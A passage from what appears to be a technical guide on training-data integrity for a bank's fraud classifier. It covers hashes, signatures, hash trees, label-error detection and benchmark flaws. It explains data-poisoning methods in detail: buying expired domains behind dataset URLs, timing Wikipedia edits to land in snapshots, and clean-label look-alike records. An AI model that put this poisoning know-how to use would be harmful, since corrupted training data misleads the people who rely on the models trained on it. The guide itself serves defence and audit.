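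| System prompt and documents | Review dates; results on common staff questions | A log of edits; results of tests with planted instructions |
| Live inputs | Records of malformed inputs; reports on drift | Independent testers' results, with the attacker's assumed powers |

The provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act must already have much of this. Its technical documentation has to describe where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them, and include dated and signed test reports and an account of the cybersecurity measures. The bank has no such duty for its fraud classifier, but an auditor could use the same list. ETSI recommends but does not require independent security testers, so an auditor who relies on ETSI should ask who ran the tests.

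Documents can describe controls that nobody uses, so the auditor could pick one wrong label and ask the bank to trace it. Staff would have to establish who wrote the label, when, and with what permission, and then identify every weekly version of the classifier trained on it. They could then try to restore the last version trained without it. ETSI recommends that operators be able to return to a known good state, and this exercise would show whether the bank can do so before Friday's retraining.

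## Verifying that data have not been changed

A bank may need to show an auditor that its training file has not changed since approval. It can compute a short value from the file at approval, compute it again just before training, and compare the two. How much a match proves depends on the method used to compute the value and on who could have replaced the value recorded at approval.

### Checksums, and how WEP failed

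The simplest such value is a *checksum*, which engineers use to detect accidental changes. A common one, CRC-32, reduces a file of any size to 32 bits, so it has about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible values. If a faulty connection scrambles the bank's nightly export at random, the damaged file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of having the original checksum. Even if this happened every night, the damage would go undetected on average only once in nearly 12 million years.

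Those odds don't apply when someone edits the file on purpose. The method for computing CRC-32 is public and uses no secret key, so an intruder who changes 400 labels can compute the checksum of the altered file and store it in place of the old one, and the bank's check will then pass.

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), an early security protocol for Wi-Fi networks, had a less obvious version of this flaw. Its designers included a CRC-32 checksum to prevent tampering and encrypted it along with the message. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) showed that an attacker could still alter messages.

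WEP encrypted data by combining them with a stream of random-looking bits that depended on a secret key. The combining operation, exclusive-or (written ⊕), flips a bit wherever the stream has a 1 and leaves it alone wherever the stream has a 0. If an attacker flips a bit of the encrypted message, the same bit therefore flips in the decrypted one. CRC-32 behaves just as predictably. Write c(M) for the checksum of message M, and D for the pattern of bits that the attacker wants to flip. Then

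c(M ⊕ D) = c(M) ⊕ c(D).

The change in the checksum depends only on D, which the attacker chose, so he could adjust the hidden checksum to fit the altered message without knowing the key or reading the message or the checksum.

Some manufacturers sold WEP with longer keys, but this made no difference because the attack didn't involve the key. The flaw also undermined secrecy, because an attacker could change the destination address on an encrypted message and get the network's access point to decrypt it and forward it to him. Borisov and colleagues acknowledge that CRC-32 was a reasonable engineering choice for speed and ease of implementation, but it was unsuitable for stopping an adversary.

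### What a key adds

Borisov and colleagues recommended a *message authentication code*, or keyed code, which the sender computes from the message and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker can't work out the right code for an altered message.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of data, computed without a key, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit fingerprint. An intruder can't make a false training file that matches the hash of the true one, but if he can overwrite the stored hash, he can replace both. The bank therefore has to keep the hash somewhere he can't write to.

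If the bank and its labelling contractor share a key, either of them could have produced a given keyed code, so the code can't settle a dispute about who supplied a bad file. A *digital signature* solves this with a pair of keys. The contractor signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

| Method | Detects random damage | Detects tampering if the stored value is safe | Detects tampering if the attacker can replace the stored value | Who can produce a valid value |
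|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Yes, almost always | No | No | Anyone |
| Cryptographic hash | Yes | Yes | No | Anyone |
| Keyed code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone who has the shared key |
| Digital signature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whoever has the signing key |

The NSA recommends "checksums and cryptographic hashes" for verifying that data have not been altered or tampered with. Listing the two together is misleading, because a bank that chose a checksum on that advice would be protected only against accidental changes.

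### From collection to training

Suppose the bank closes each week's batch of transactions on Monday and retrains the classifier on Friday. The bank should hash the batch as soon as it arrives, since a hash can't detect earlier changes. NSA wants organisations to check for false or malicious material before hashing, and not to store data that look suspicious.

The bank then signs a short statement containing the hash, the source, the number of records and the week. Without the week, an intruder could replace Monday's batch with one from March, and the old signature would still be valid. WEP had a similar weakness. Its standard allowed senders to reuse a number that was supposed to vary between messages, so receivers accepted messages in which an attacker had reused an old one.

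Between Monday and Friday, analysts will correct some labels. The NSA advises that whoever makes a revision should sign it, and that the database should store the revised record as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. These entries belong in an *append-only log*, which people can add to but not edit. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters entry 50 also has to alter entry 51 and every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could do that, so the bank can regularly send the latest hash to its auditor, who will notice if the log no longer matches it.

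The NSA concedes that organisations sometimes need to delete old material, which an append-only log doesn't allow. One solution is to store the transactions elsewhere and put only their hashes in the log. The bank can then delete a customer's record without breaking the chain.

On Friday, the training job checks the signatures and recomputes the hashes. If any check fails, the NSA advises aborting the training and auditing the database. The job should train on the same copy that it checked, because someone could otherwise swap the file after the check. The training script also needs its own signed hash, since it affects what the classifier learns. The bank can sign the finished model file in the same way.

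These steps would help explain the 400 labels that flipped overnight. If an intruder edited the stored file directly, Friday's check would fail and the log would have no matching entries. If a faulty script made the changes through its own authorised account, the check would pass and the log would identify the script. The log would also identify an analyst who flipped the labels for a bribe, but it couldn't show the bribe.

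### Proving that one record belongs to a million

If the whole batch has a single hash, an auditor who wants to check one transaction needs all 1,000,000 to recompute the hash. If the check fails, he can't tell which transaction changed. A *hash tree* solves both problems.

The bank hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until only one value, the *root*, remains. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is

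H(H(a, b), H(c, d)),

where H is the hash function. The bank signs the root. To prove that the third record belongs to the signed set, it gives the auditor that record together with d and H(a, b). The auditor hashes the record to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and checks that the answer equals the signed root.

Each round halves the number of values, so 1,000,000 records are reduced to one value after 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The proof for any record therefore needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A list of every record's hash would take up 32 megabytes. To pass off a false record as part of the set, the bank would have to find different data with the same hash, which isn't feasible.

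The tree also helps locate changes. If two copies of the batch have different roots, an engineer can compare the copies' hashes for each half of the batch, then split any half that differs and repeat. Finding 400 changed labels this way takes fewer than 16,000 comparisons. After an analyst corrects one label, the bank only has to recompute 21 hashes and sign the new root.

However, the tree can't show that the set is complete. If the export drops one branch's records before the bank builds the tree, every remaining record will still have a valid proof. The auditor also needs to compare the number of records with a count from the payment system.

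### Web addresses whose contents change

The bank collects its own transactions, so it can hash them on arrival. The supplier of the assistant's language model probably relies on web data, which can change before the supplier downloads them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines two ways an attacker could exploit this.

In *split-view poisoning*, an attacker buys expired domains on a dataset's list of web addresses and replaces the images there. Maintainers publish only addresses and captions because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later.

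Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, they bought six domains from each, recorded the incoming requests for a year, and returned only "not found" errors. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six. By this strict test, they observed more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

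The $60 and $1,000 figures that NSA quotes come from this study. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M. The paper is inconsistent about what $1,000 would buy. Its text gives 0.02% to 0.79% of each dataset, while the minimum figures in its table run from 0.01% to 0.61%. Both ranges reach the 0.01% that earlier research had found sufficient for some attacks. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

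Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had bought domains to manipulate the data. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018, they found one, which a domain speculator was using to serve advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a sample of the altered domains there.

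### Edits timed for a snapshot

The second attack, *frontrunning poisoning*, targets datasets built from regular copies of a changing website. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month, and many language models are trained on them. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures a malicious edit before they remove it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

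The snapshot program worked through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They also found, in 18 months of edit history, that roughly 32% of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour. From these two findings, they estimated that if someone tampered with every article at a well-chosen moment, the snapshot would capture 6.5% of the edits. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

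The researchers calculated these figures without making any edits themselves. They assumed that Wikipedia would not block the attacker or limit the rate of edits, and acknowledged that it probably would. But they also allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker might try again. NSA repeats the 6.5% figure without these caveats. The figure is best read as evidence that someone could get a modest number of chosen edits into a snapshot, not as a forecast that 6.5% of Wikipedia would be false.

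Hashing the snapshot doesn't help, because the malicious edit is already in it. Carlini and colleagues propose changing the timing instead. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, the attacker could no longer predict when a given article would be copied, and about 90% of articles would be safe from a randomly timed edit. Wikipedia could also hold the snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure works against an edit that no human reader recognises as harmful.

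### What curators have changed

Dataset maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image along with its address, so that users can discard any download that doesn't match. When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only two of the ten datasets they examined had such hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two ignored them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six more datasets added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded. However, three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes.

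LAION (2024), the organisation behind several of these datasets, says it computed its image hashes in March 2023 in response to the study. It mentions MD5 and SHA-1, two older hash functions, whereas Carlini and colleagues report SHA-256. Researchers can now construct pairs of files that share an MD5 or SHA-1 hash, so someone who prepared two such pictures before LAION listed the first could later swap in the second without detection. This method doesn't let an attacker match a picture that someone else has already made.

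The date on which hashes are computed also matters. According to Carlini and colleagues, the original image files of LAION-400M did not survive, so its hashes were probably computed from a later download. If so, any image that had changed before that download would still pass a hash check.

Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem before the paper came out. In May 2025, the NSA still said the snapshots happened at known times and recommended that Wikipedia randomise their order or freeze edits for review. This suggests that Wikipedia had not adopted either defence, although the NSA relied heavily on the 2023 study.

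Other curators avoid the problem by storing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this because other people can change what a web link leads to, so maintainers would otherwise have to keep monitoring the links. Its images are in the public domain, so copyright is less of an obstacle than for most collections.

Some datasets still provide lists of web addresses rather than the images themselves. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading 100,000 images from one such dataset, Incidents1M, which consists of addresses and labels. The download program gives a file its final name only after the complete image has arrived, which keeps out partial downloads and error pages saved as images. This protects well against accidents, but a complete image can still be a different picture from the one that people originally labelled, and only a comparison with the original would reveal this.

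### Rejecting harmless changes

A resized photograph fails a hash check just as a malicious replacement does. Carlini and colleagues measured how many images fail in Conceptual Captions, for which they had the original files from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who discarded every mismatch would lose 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available. Nearly all of those changes were probably harmless, since the search for attacks on this dataset had found only the speculator's advertisements.

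Changes can also accumulate quickly. In LAION-400M, 175 million images had changed within about five months of the dataset's release, and 183 million had changed within nine months. Those figures come from a looser test that compares numerical summaries of what the images show, so they aren't directly comparable with the 62%.

Many images fail to download, so their hashes can't be checked. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports on a large download of DataComp, another list of image addresses. By 3 April 2026 the program had tried 372 million addresses and retrieved something from 76.1% of them. It failed on 2.9%, nearly 11 million, because the domain name could not be found. Some of those domains may be for sale, but the download didn't include a check for this.

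A *perceptual hash*, by contrast, stays nearly the same when an image is resized or compressed. COYO-700M includes one for each image. However, an attacker can design a harmful image with the same perceptual hash as the original. Perceptual hashes are therefore useful for estimating how many mismatches are harmless, but not for accepting images that someone may have tampered with. The NSA recommends that curators regularly download their own lists again and remove or review whatever has changed.

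If a software update changes the date format in a bank's records, every record's hash will change even though the transactions are still correct. The bank can prevent this by converting records to a fixed format before hashing them. If 400 records in a batch of one million have been altered, a hash tree also lets the bank set those aside and keep the rest.

Automatically discarding records that fail verification can create another risk. A fraudster with access to the database could corrupt the records of past gift-card fraud so that the bank discards them and trains its classifier on fewer such cases. The bank should count the rejected records by type and stop retraining if one type makes up an unusual share of them.

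### Valid signatures on false data

A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key approved exactly these data. If a bribed bank analyst labels a fraud "legitimate" and signs the entry, it will pass every check in this section. If the bribery is later discovered, the bank can use his signature to find everything else he labelled. Detecting labels that were false from the start requires other methods, which test the data themselves.

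In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion images, contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Checking the images against their original hashes would only have confirmed that they had not changed. LAION instead compared its hashes with child-protection organisations' lists of known illegal images, and removed 2,236 links without having to open them. This method can find only images that someone has already identified as illegal.

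General web crawls have no trusted original to hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. But a mistake repeated on many websites would also pass.

*Content credentials* are signed metadata that can record who made a file, which tools they used and what edits followed. They could help users reject fewer harmless changes. For example, a website that resizes a photograph could record and sign that step, and a user who trusts the website could then accept the new version even though its hash no longer matches the original's.

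The NSA recommends content credentials for tracking provenance, but quotes a warning that they can't establish whether content is true. For example, a customer disputing a payment might send the bank a photograph of a receipt. The credentials might show that a particular phone took the photograph and that nobody edited it afterwards, but the receipt itself could still be forged. An image without credentials isn't necessarily suspicious, since many cameras and programs don't add them.

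Provenance standards for whole datasets have similar limits, and curators use them unevenly. According to *Theia*, Incidents1M gives users only labels and web addresses. The captions released with *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework* in 2026 come with SHA-256 hashes and a record in Croissant 1.1, a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets. The record includes fields for the captions' source data and the process that generated the captions. All of the release's Croissant records pass an automatic validator, which can check whether the fields follow the required format but not whether the curator named the right source.

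## Testing whether data are correct

A signed, unaltered label can still be wrong, so the bank also has to check what its data contain. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, a program can't find repeated payments if half of the dates are unreadable.

### Checking each record

Format checks test whether each field has the right form. An amount must be a number, a date must exist in the calendar, and a country code must be on the official list. Range checks catch values that can't be true, such as a payment dated next year or a refund larger than the original purchase.

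Many mistakes pass both. If a terminal in Tokyo sends ¥5,000 and the export job records it as $5,000, the recorded value is well-formed and plausible in size. The bank would notice the mistake only by comparing groups of records and seeing that the typical payment at that terminal had risen more than a hundredfold. NSA gives a similar example of an upstream system switching from miles to kilometres.

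A hasty repair of missing values can make the data worse. A script that fills blank amounts with zero enters false amounts. Deleting every incomplete record isn't safe either. If one manufacturer's terminals never send a country code, deletion would remove every payment from shops that use them from the bank's data.

Metadata, the information that describes the data, can also be missing. The NSA recommends checking that it is complete and consistent before training, and filling gaps from trusted reference data. For the fraud labels, the most important item is probably the date someone assigned the label. Customers can take weeks to spot a fraudulent payment, so a "legitimate" label assigned two days after a purchase may only mean that nobody has complained yet. The same label assigned after 90 days is much stronger evidence that the payment was legitimate, but the bank can't tell the two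 apart without the date.

### Duplicates and memorised text

Exact duplicates are easy to find by hashing each record and looking for repeated hashes. The bank must include the transaction number in the hash, because a customer can buy two identical coffees within a minute and the records could otherwise look like duplicates. Near-duplicates are harder to find. NSA notes that they may differ only in formatting, abbreviations or small errors, and suggests clustering and fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two records are.

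Duplicates give some cases too much weight in training. They can also inflate test scores if one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2021) reports that such overlap affected more than 4% of the validation data in standard language datasets. It also reports that one 61-word sentence appeared over 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web text.

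Accidental duplicates in training data can also help an attacker. Language models memorise some of their training text, and someone who can query a model may be able to extract it. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on the original datasets copied more than 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Models trained on the same datasets without duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often, and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

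Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that appeared once. Methods for detecting memorised text did little better than chance on sequences without duplicates. If the bank trained its assistant on staff emails, the assistant would therefore be far more likely to reveal a customer's account details if they were quoted in ten replies than if they appeared in a single message.

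Removing only exact copies leaves some of the risk. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* that an altered copy could contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. The ten email replies would probably differ in their greetings and signatures, so a search for identical messages would miss them. Since models sometimes memorise text that appears only once, the bank should keep account details out of the training data altogether.

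### Agreement between labels

To check how reliable its labels are, the bank can have two analysts label the same payments independently. The percentage of payments on which they agree is misleading when fraud is rare. Suppose that out of 10,000 payments, both analysts mark 60 as fraud, each marks another 40 that the other calls legitimate, and both call the remaining 9,860 legitimate. They agree on 99.2% of payments, but two analysts who each marked 1% of payments as fraud at random would agree on 98.02%.

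*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.992 − 0.9802) ÷ 0.0198, or about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The analysts need better labelling rules for the doubtful cases. But kappa can't reveal a mistake that both analysts make, and paying for two opinions on all 1,000,000 transactions would be very expensive.

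### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that uses a model to pick out labels that people should recheck. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

The bank first divides its transactions into four parts. It trains a model on three of them, uses that model to score the fourth, and repeats this until every transaction has a probability of fraud from a model that didn't train on it. (This is another reason to remove duplicates first, since a model that has seen a copy of a record may simply repeat its label.)

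Next, the bank computes a threshold for each class:

t(fraud) = the average predicted probability of fraud among records labelled "fraud",

and likewise for "legitimate". Suppose these come to 0.70 and 0.997. A record counts as confidently fraudulent if its predicted probability of fraud is at least 0.70, and as confidently legitimate if its probability of being legitimate is at least 0.997. If a record passed both thresholds, the bank would choose the class with the higher probability. Records that pass neither stay out of the count.

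| Label in the data | Confidently fraud | Confidently legitimate | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fraud" | 6,860 | 140 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| "Legitimate" | 900 | 899,100 | 90,000 | 990,000 |

The bank then scales each row up to its full total. In the first row, 140 of the 7,000 counted records look legitimate, which suggests about 200 out of 10,000. In the second, 900 out of 900,000 suggests about 990 out of 990,000. The estimates are:

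| Label in the data | Truly fraud | Truly legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Fraud" | 9,800 | 200 |
| "Legitimate" | 990 | 989,010 |

About 9% of true frauds have the label "legitimate" (990 of an estimated 10,790). Fraud is so rare that the error rate across all labels still appears to be only 0.12%.

Finally, the bank sends analysts the 900 and 140 records whose labels conflict with a confident prediction. It ranks them by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the other label, with the largest gap first.

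Separate thresholds matter because models are often more confident about one class than another. If the bank's model rarely gave even real frauds a probability above 0.4, a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss most of the wrong labels. A threshold based on the average would fall with the model's confidence.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and no correct ones, provided that examples of each class receive the correct label more often than any particular wrong one, and that the model's errors are too small to push probabilities across the thresholds. They also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. At the bank, that would mean analysts are as likely to mislabel an obvious fraud as a subtle one, which is surely false. The estimates are still useful for deciding where to look for wrong labels, but the bank shouldn't treat 990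 as a measurement.

### Coverage

A dataset can have perfect labels and still lack cases the system will encounter. The bank can compare its training data with recent live payments, broken down by branch, country, type of purchase and size. It should also compare combinations of these, since a dataset can have many foreign payments and many large payments but few large foreign ones.

Tests are also less conclusive for groups with few examples. If the test set contains 12 frauds on a new instant-transfer service and the classifier catches all of them, its true miss rate on such frauds could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The NSA advises developers to identify edge cases that could make a model malfunction. For the assistant, the bank could compare the questions staff ask with the topics its documents cover.

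### Errors in famous test sets

The test set needs all of these checks too, because wrong labels there can make a worse model score higher. Suppose the bank's test set contains 1,000 frauds, of which 92 are labeled "legitimate". A classifier that catches all 1,000 appears to raise 92 false alarms, while one that has learned the analysts' mistake and misses only those 92 gets a perfect score on these cases.

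Researchers long treated the labels in public test sets as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used test sets. They showed each flagged example to five paid workers and counted its label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. For the two largest datasets, they checked only a random sample of the flagged examples.

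"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the test sets of ten datasets. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. In ImageNet, probably the most influential image dataset, reviewers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 examples. These figures are lower bounds because reviewers checked only examples that an algorithm had flagged.

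Correcting the errors in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image set, did not change the ranking of the models. But the larger models tended to reproduce the wrong labels, and did worse than smaller ones on those examples once the labels were corrected. If the prevalence of originally mislabelled examples in ImageNet had risen by just 6%, a small model, ResNet-18, would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50. A company with noisier data than ImageNet could therefore pick the wrong model if it never corrected its test set.

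More recent audits of tests for language models have found many errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, contain errors. Its own audit used three AI models as reviewers and removed 3,634 of 69,168 test items, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% in a medical test.

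*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in tests of safety and alignment (42.2%). These figures include problems with instructions and grading as well as wrong answers, so they aren't comparable with the 3.3% from 2021. They also come from an automated auditor, which can make mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers nine benchmarks and reports that manual inspection confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

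### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and passes if its solution satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024. Software engineers had first reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, with three engineers assigned to each task, and filtered out the flawed ones.

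OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every issue they raised.

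At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

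The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. The audit would have missed any tests that accept wrong solutions in the 362 tasks it did not cover.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned an unstated requirement, apparently recalled from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This exposure helped more because the tests were flawed, since a model that had memorized the original solution could meet requirements it could not otherwise have guessed.

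As a result, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the public part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in the meantime. However, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks and found serious flaws in about 30% of them, again including overly strict tests.

### FrontierMath

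FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written and vetted by experts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains it with funding from OpenAI, which has access to part of the set. The problems come in four tiers, and Tier 4 is the hardest.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but completed a human review before publishing new scores. It released the corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

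Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the corrected version of the benchmark, but all scored higher. This suggests that many of the errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong. Such errors also limited how high a model could score on the old version. Epoch changed or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If right answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62%. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored 88% on the corrected tier.

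Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after it. The two figures come from different sources, and the correction probably can't explain the whole difference. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 problems at first and then solved all 12 that Epoch repaired, its score would have reached only about 70%. Chance or different test settings may account for the rest. Still, anyone who judged the model's ability by the old score would have badly underestimated it.

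### When the checks themselves go wrong

Cleaning data can introduce new errors. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which Balepur and colleagues had three language models repair flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automated checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions. The bank should therefore keep the old value whenever it corrects a label and check a sample of the corrections.

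A check can also fail to run without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examines tests that alter the format of a question to see whether a model's score changes. On the TruthfulQA and BBQ benchmarks, none of the alterations reached the scoring program, so an unchanged score would not have been evidence that the model could handle different formats.

The bank can guard against this by planting errors. If it flips 100 labels in a copy of the data and confident learning flags 60 of them, the method is running and catches roughly 60% of errors like those. The result won't carry over to other kinds of errors, particularly ones designed to escape notice.

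### Valid records that look wrong, and harmful ones that look right

In the 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, people confirmed that an average of only 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The method also flagged correctly labelled images, including a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aircraft, labelled "airplane". *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the label errors that confident learning identified and those that people recognised.

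If the 51% error rate also held for the bank's 1,040 flagged records, about 510 of them would be correct. Many would be legitimate payments that look like fraud, such as a customer's first purchase abroad. The classifier needs these to learn when not to block a card, so deleting every flagged record could make it worse for the customers it already serves poorly. Simple range filters can also remove useful records. If the bank discarded the largest 0.1% of payments as outliers, it would lose 1,000 records, and the classifier would have no examples of very large frauds to learn from.

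Confident learning can also miss errors concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose the data contain 450 similar gift-card frauds and a bribed analyst has labelled 400 of them "legitimate". The wrong labels are spread across all four parts of the data, so each model learns from them and gives such payments a fraud probability of about 11% (50 in 450). This is too low to count as confidently fraudulent and too high to count as confidently legitimate, so the bank flags none of the 450. A cruder method that trusted whichever class had the higher probability would flag the 50 correct labels as errors, and an automatic repair would then change them to "legitimate" too. The same could happen by accident if a labelling guide described gift-card fraud incorrectly.

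An attacker may not need false labels. A fraudster could make several hundred genuine purchases that resemble the frauds he is planning. Each record would be well formed, complete, unique and correctly labelled "legitimate", and the purchases might even improve the dataset's coverage. But the classifier could learn to classify the planned frauds as legitimate too. The NSA recommends anomaly detection to remove suspicious records before training, but this works only if the harmful records look unusual. Defending against harmful records that look ordinary requires filters designed to detect poisoned data, or training methods that limit how much any small group of records can change the model.

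## Measuring how corrupted training data harms a model

Even careful checks will leave some wrong labels among the bank's 1,000,000 transactions. The damage depends on which transactions are mislabeled as well as how many. For example, 400 wrong labels scattered over all kinds of payment may hardly change the classifier, but the same number all in one kind of fraud may stop it from catching that fraud.

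### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

During training, each record nudges the model's weights. Suppose each bad record pushes one particular weight up or down by one unit. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, most of the pushes cancel. Each push has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent pushes add up to n, so the typical size of the total is √n:

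random errors: typical total ≈ √n

errors chosen to agree: total = n

If 10,000 bad records each move a model weight by one unit in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the weight typically moves about 100 units. If an attacker chooses the records so that they all move the weight in the same direction, it moves 10,000 units. An attacker therefore needs only 100 well-chosen records to move the weight as far as 10,000 random ones typically would.

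Accidental errors can also add up. If one labeller misunderstands a rule and makes the same mistake 10,000 times, every error pushes the same way and the total is 10,000. If only 55% of the errors push up and 45% push down, the total still averages 1,000, ten times the typical total for random errors. When the bank finds a batch of wrong labels, it should therefore check whether they have a common cause.

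Real training is more complicated than a sum, because each push depends on what the model has already learned, and a large model can memorise individual records. Random errors also aren't neutral when one class is rare. Suppose 1% of payments are frauds and a faulty script flips 1% of all labels at random. About 9,900 legitimate payments become "frauds", while only about 100 frauds become "legitimate", so half of the records labelled "fraud" are now wrong. A payment whose true probability of fraud is p gets the label "fraud" with probability

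p + 0.01(1 − 2p).

The apparent risk of a perfectly safe payment rises from 0 to 1%, while a payment with a 50% risk stays at 50%. The order from least to most suspicious doesn't change, so with enough data the classifier could still rank payments correctly. But the bank might have to adjust the score at which it blocks them.

### How much random error a model can absorb

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. With 100 added on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, only about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 from pure guessing. Their best network still recognised 91% of the digits in a clean test set. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels for each correct one. They argued that the noisy labels "roughly cancel out", leaving a small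 but consistent signal from the correct ones.

The networks needed enough correct labels to learn despite the wrong ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The correct label also had to be more common than any particular wrong one. When the researchers made one wrong label more common than the others, accuracy stayed high until that label was almost as common as the correct one.

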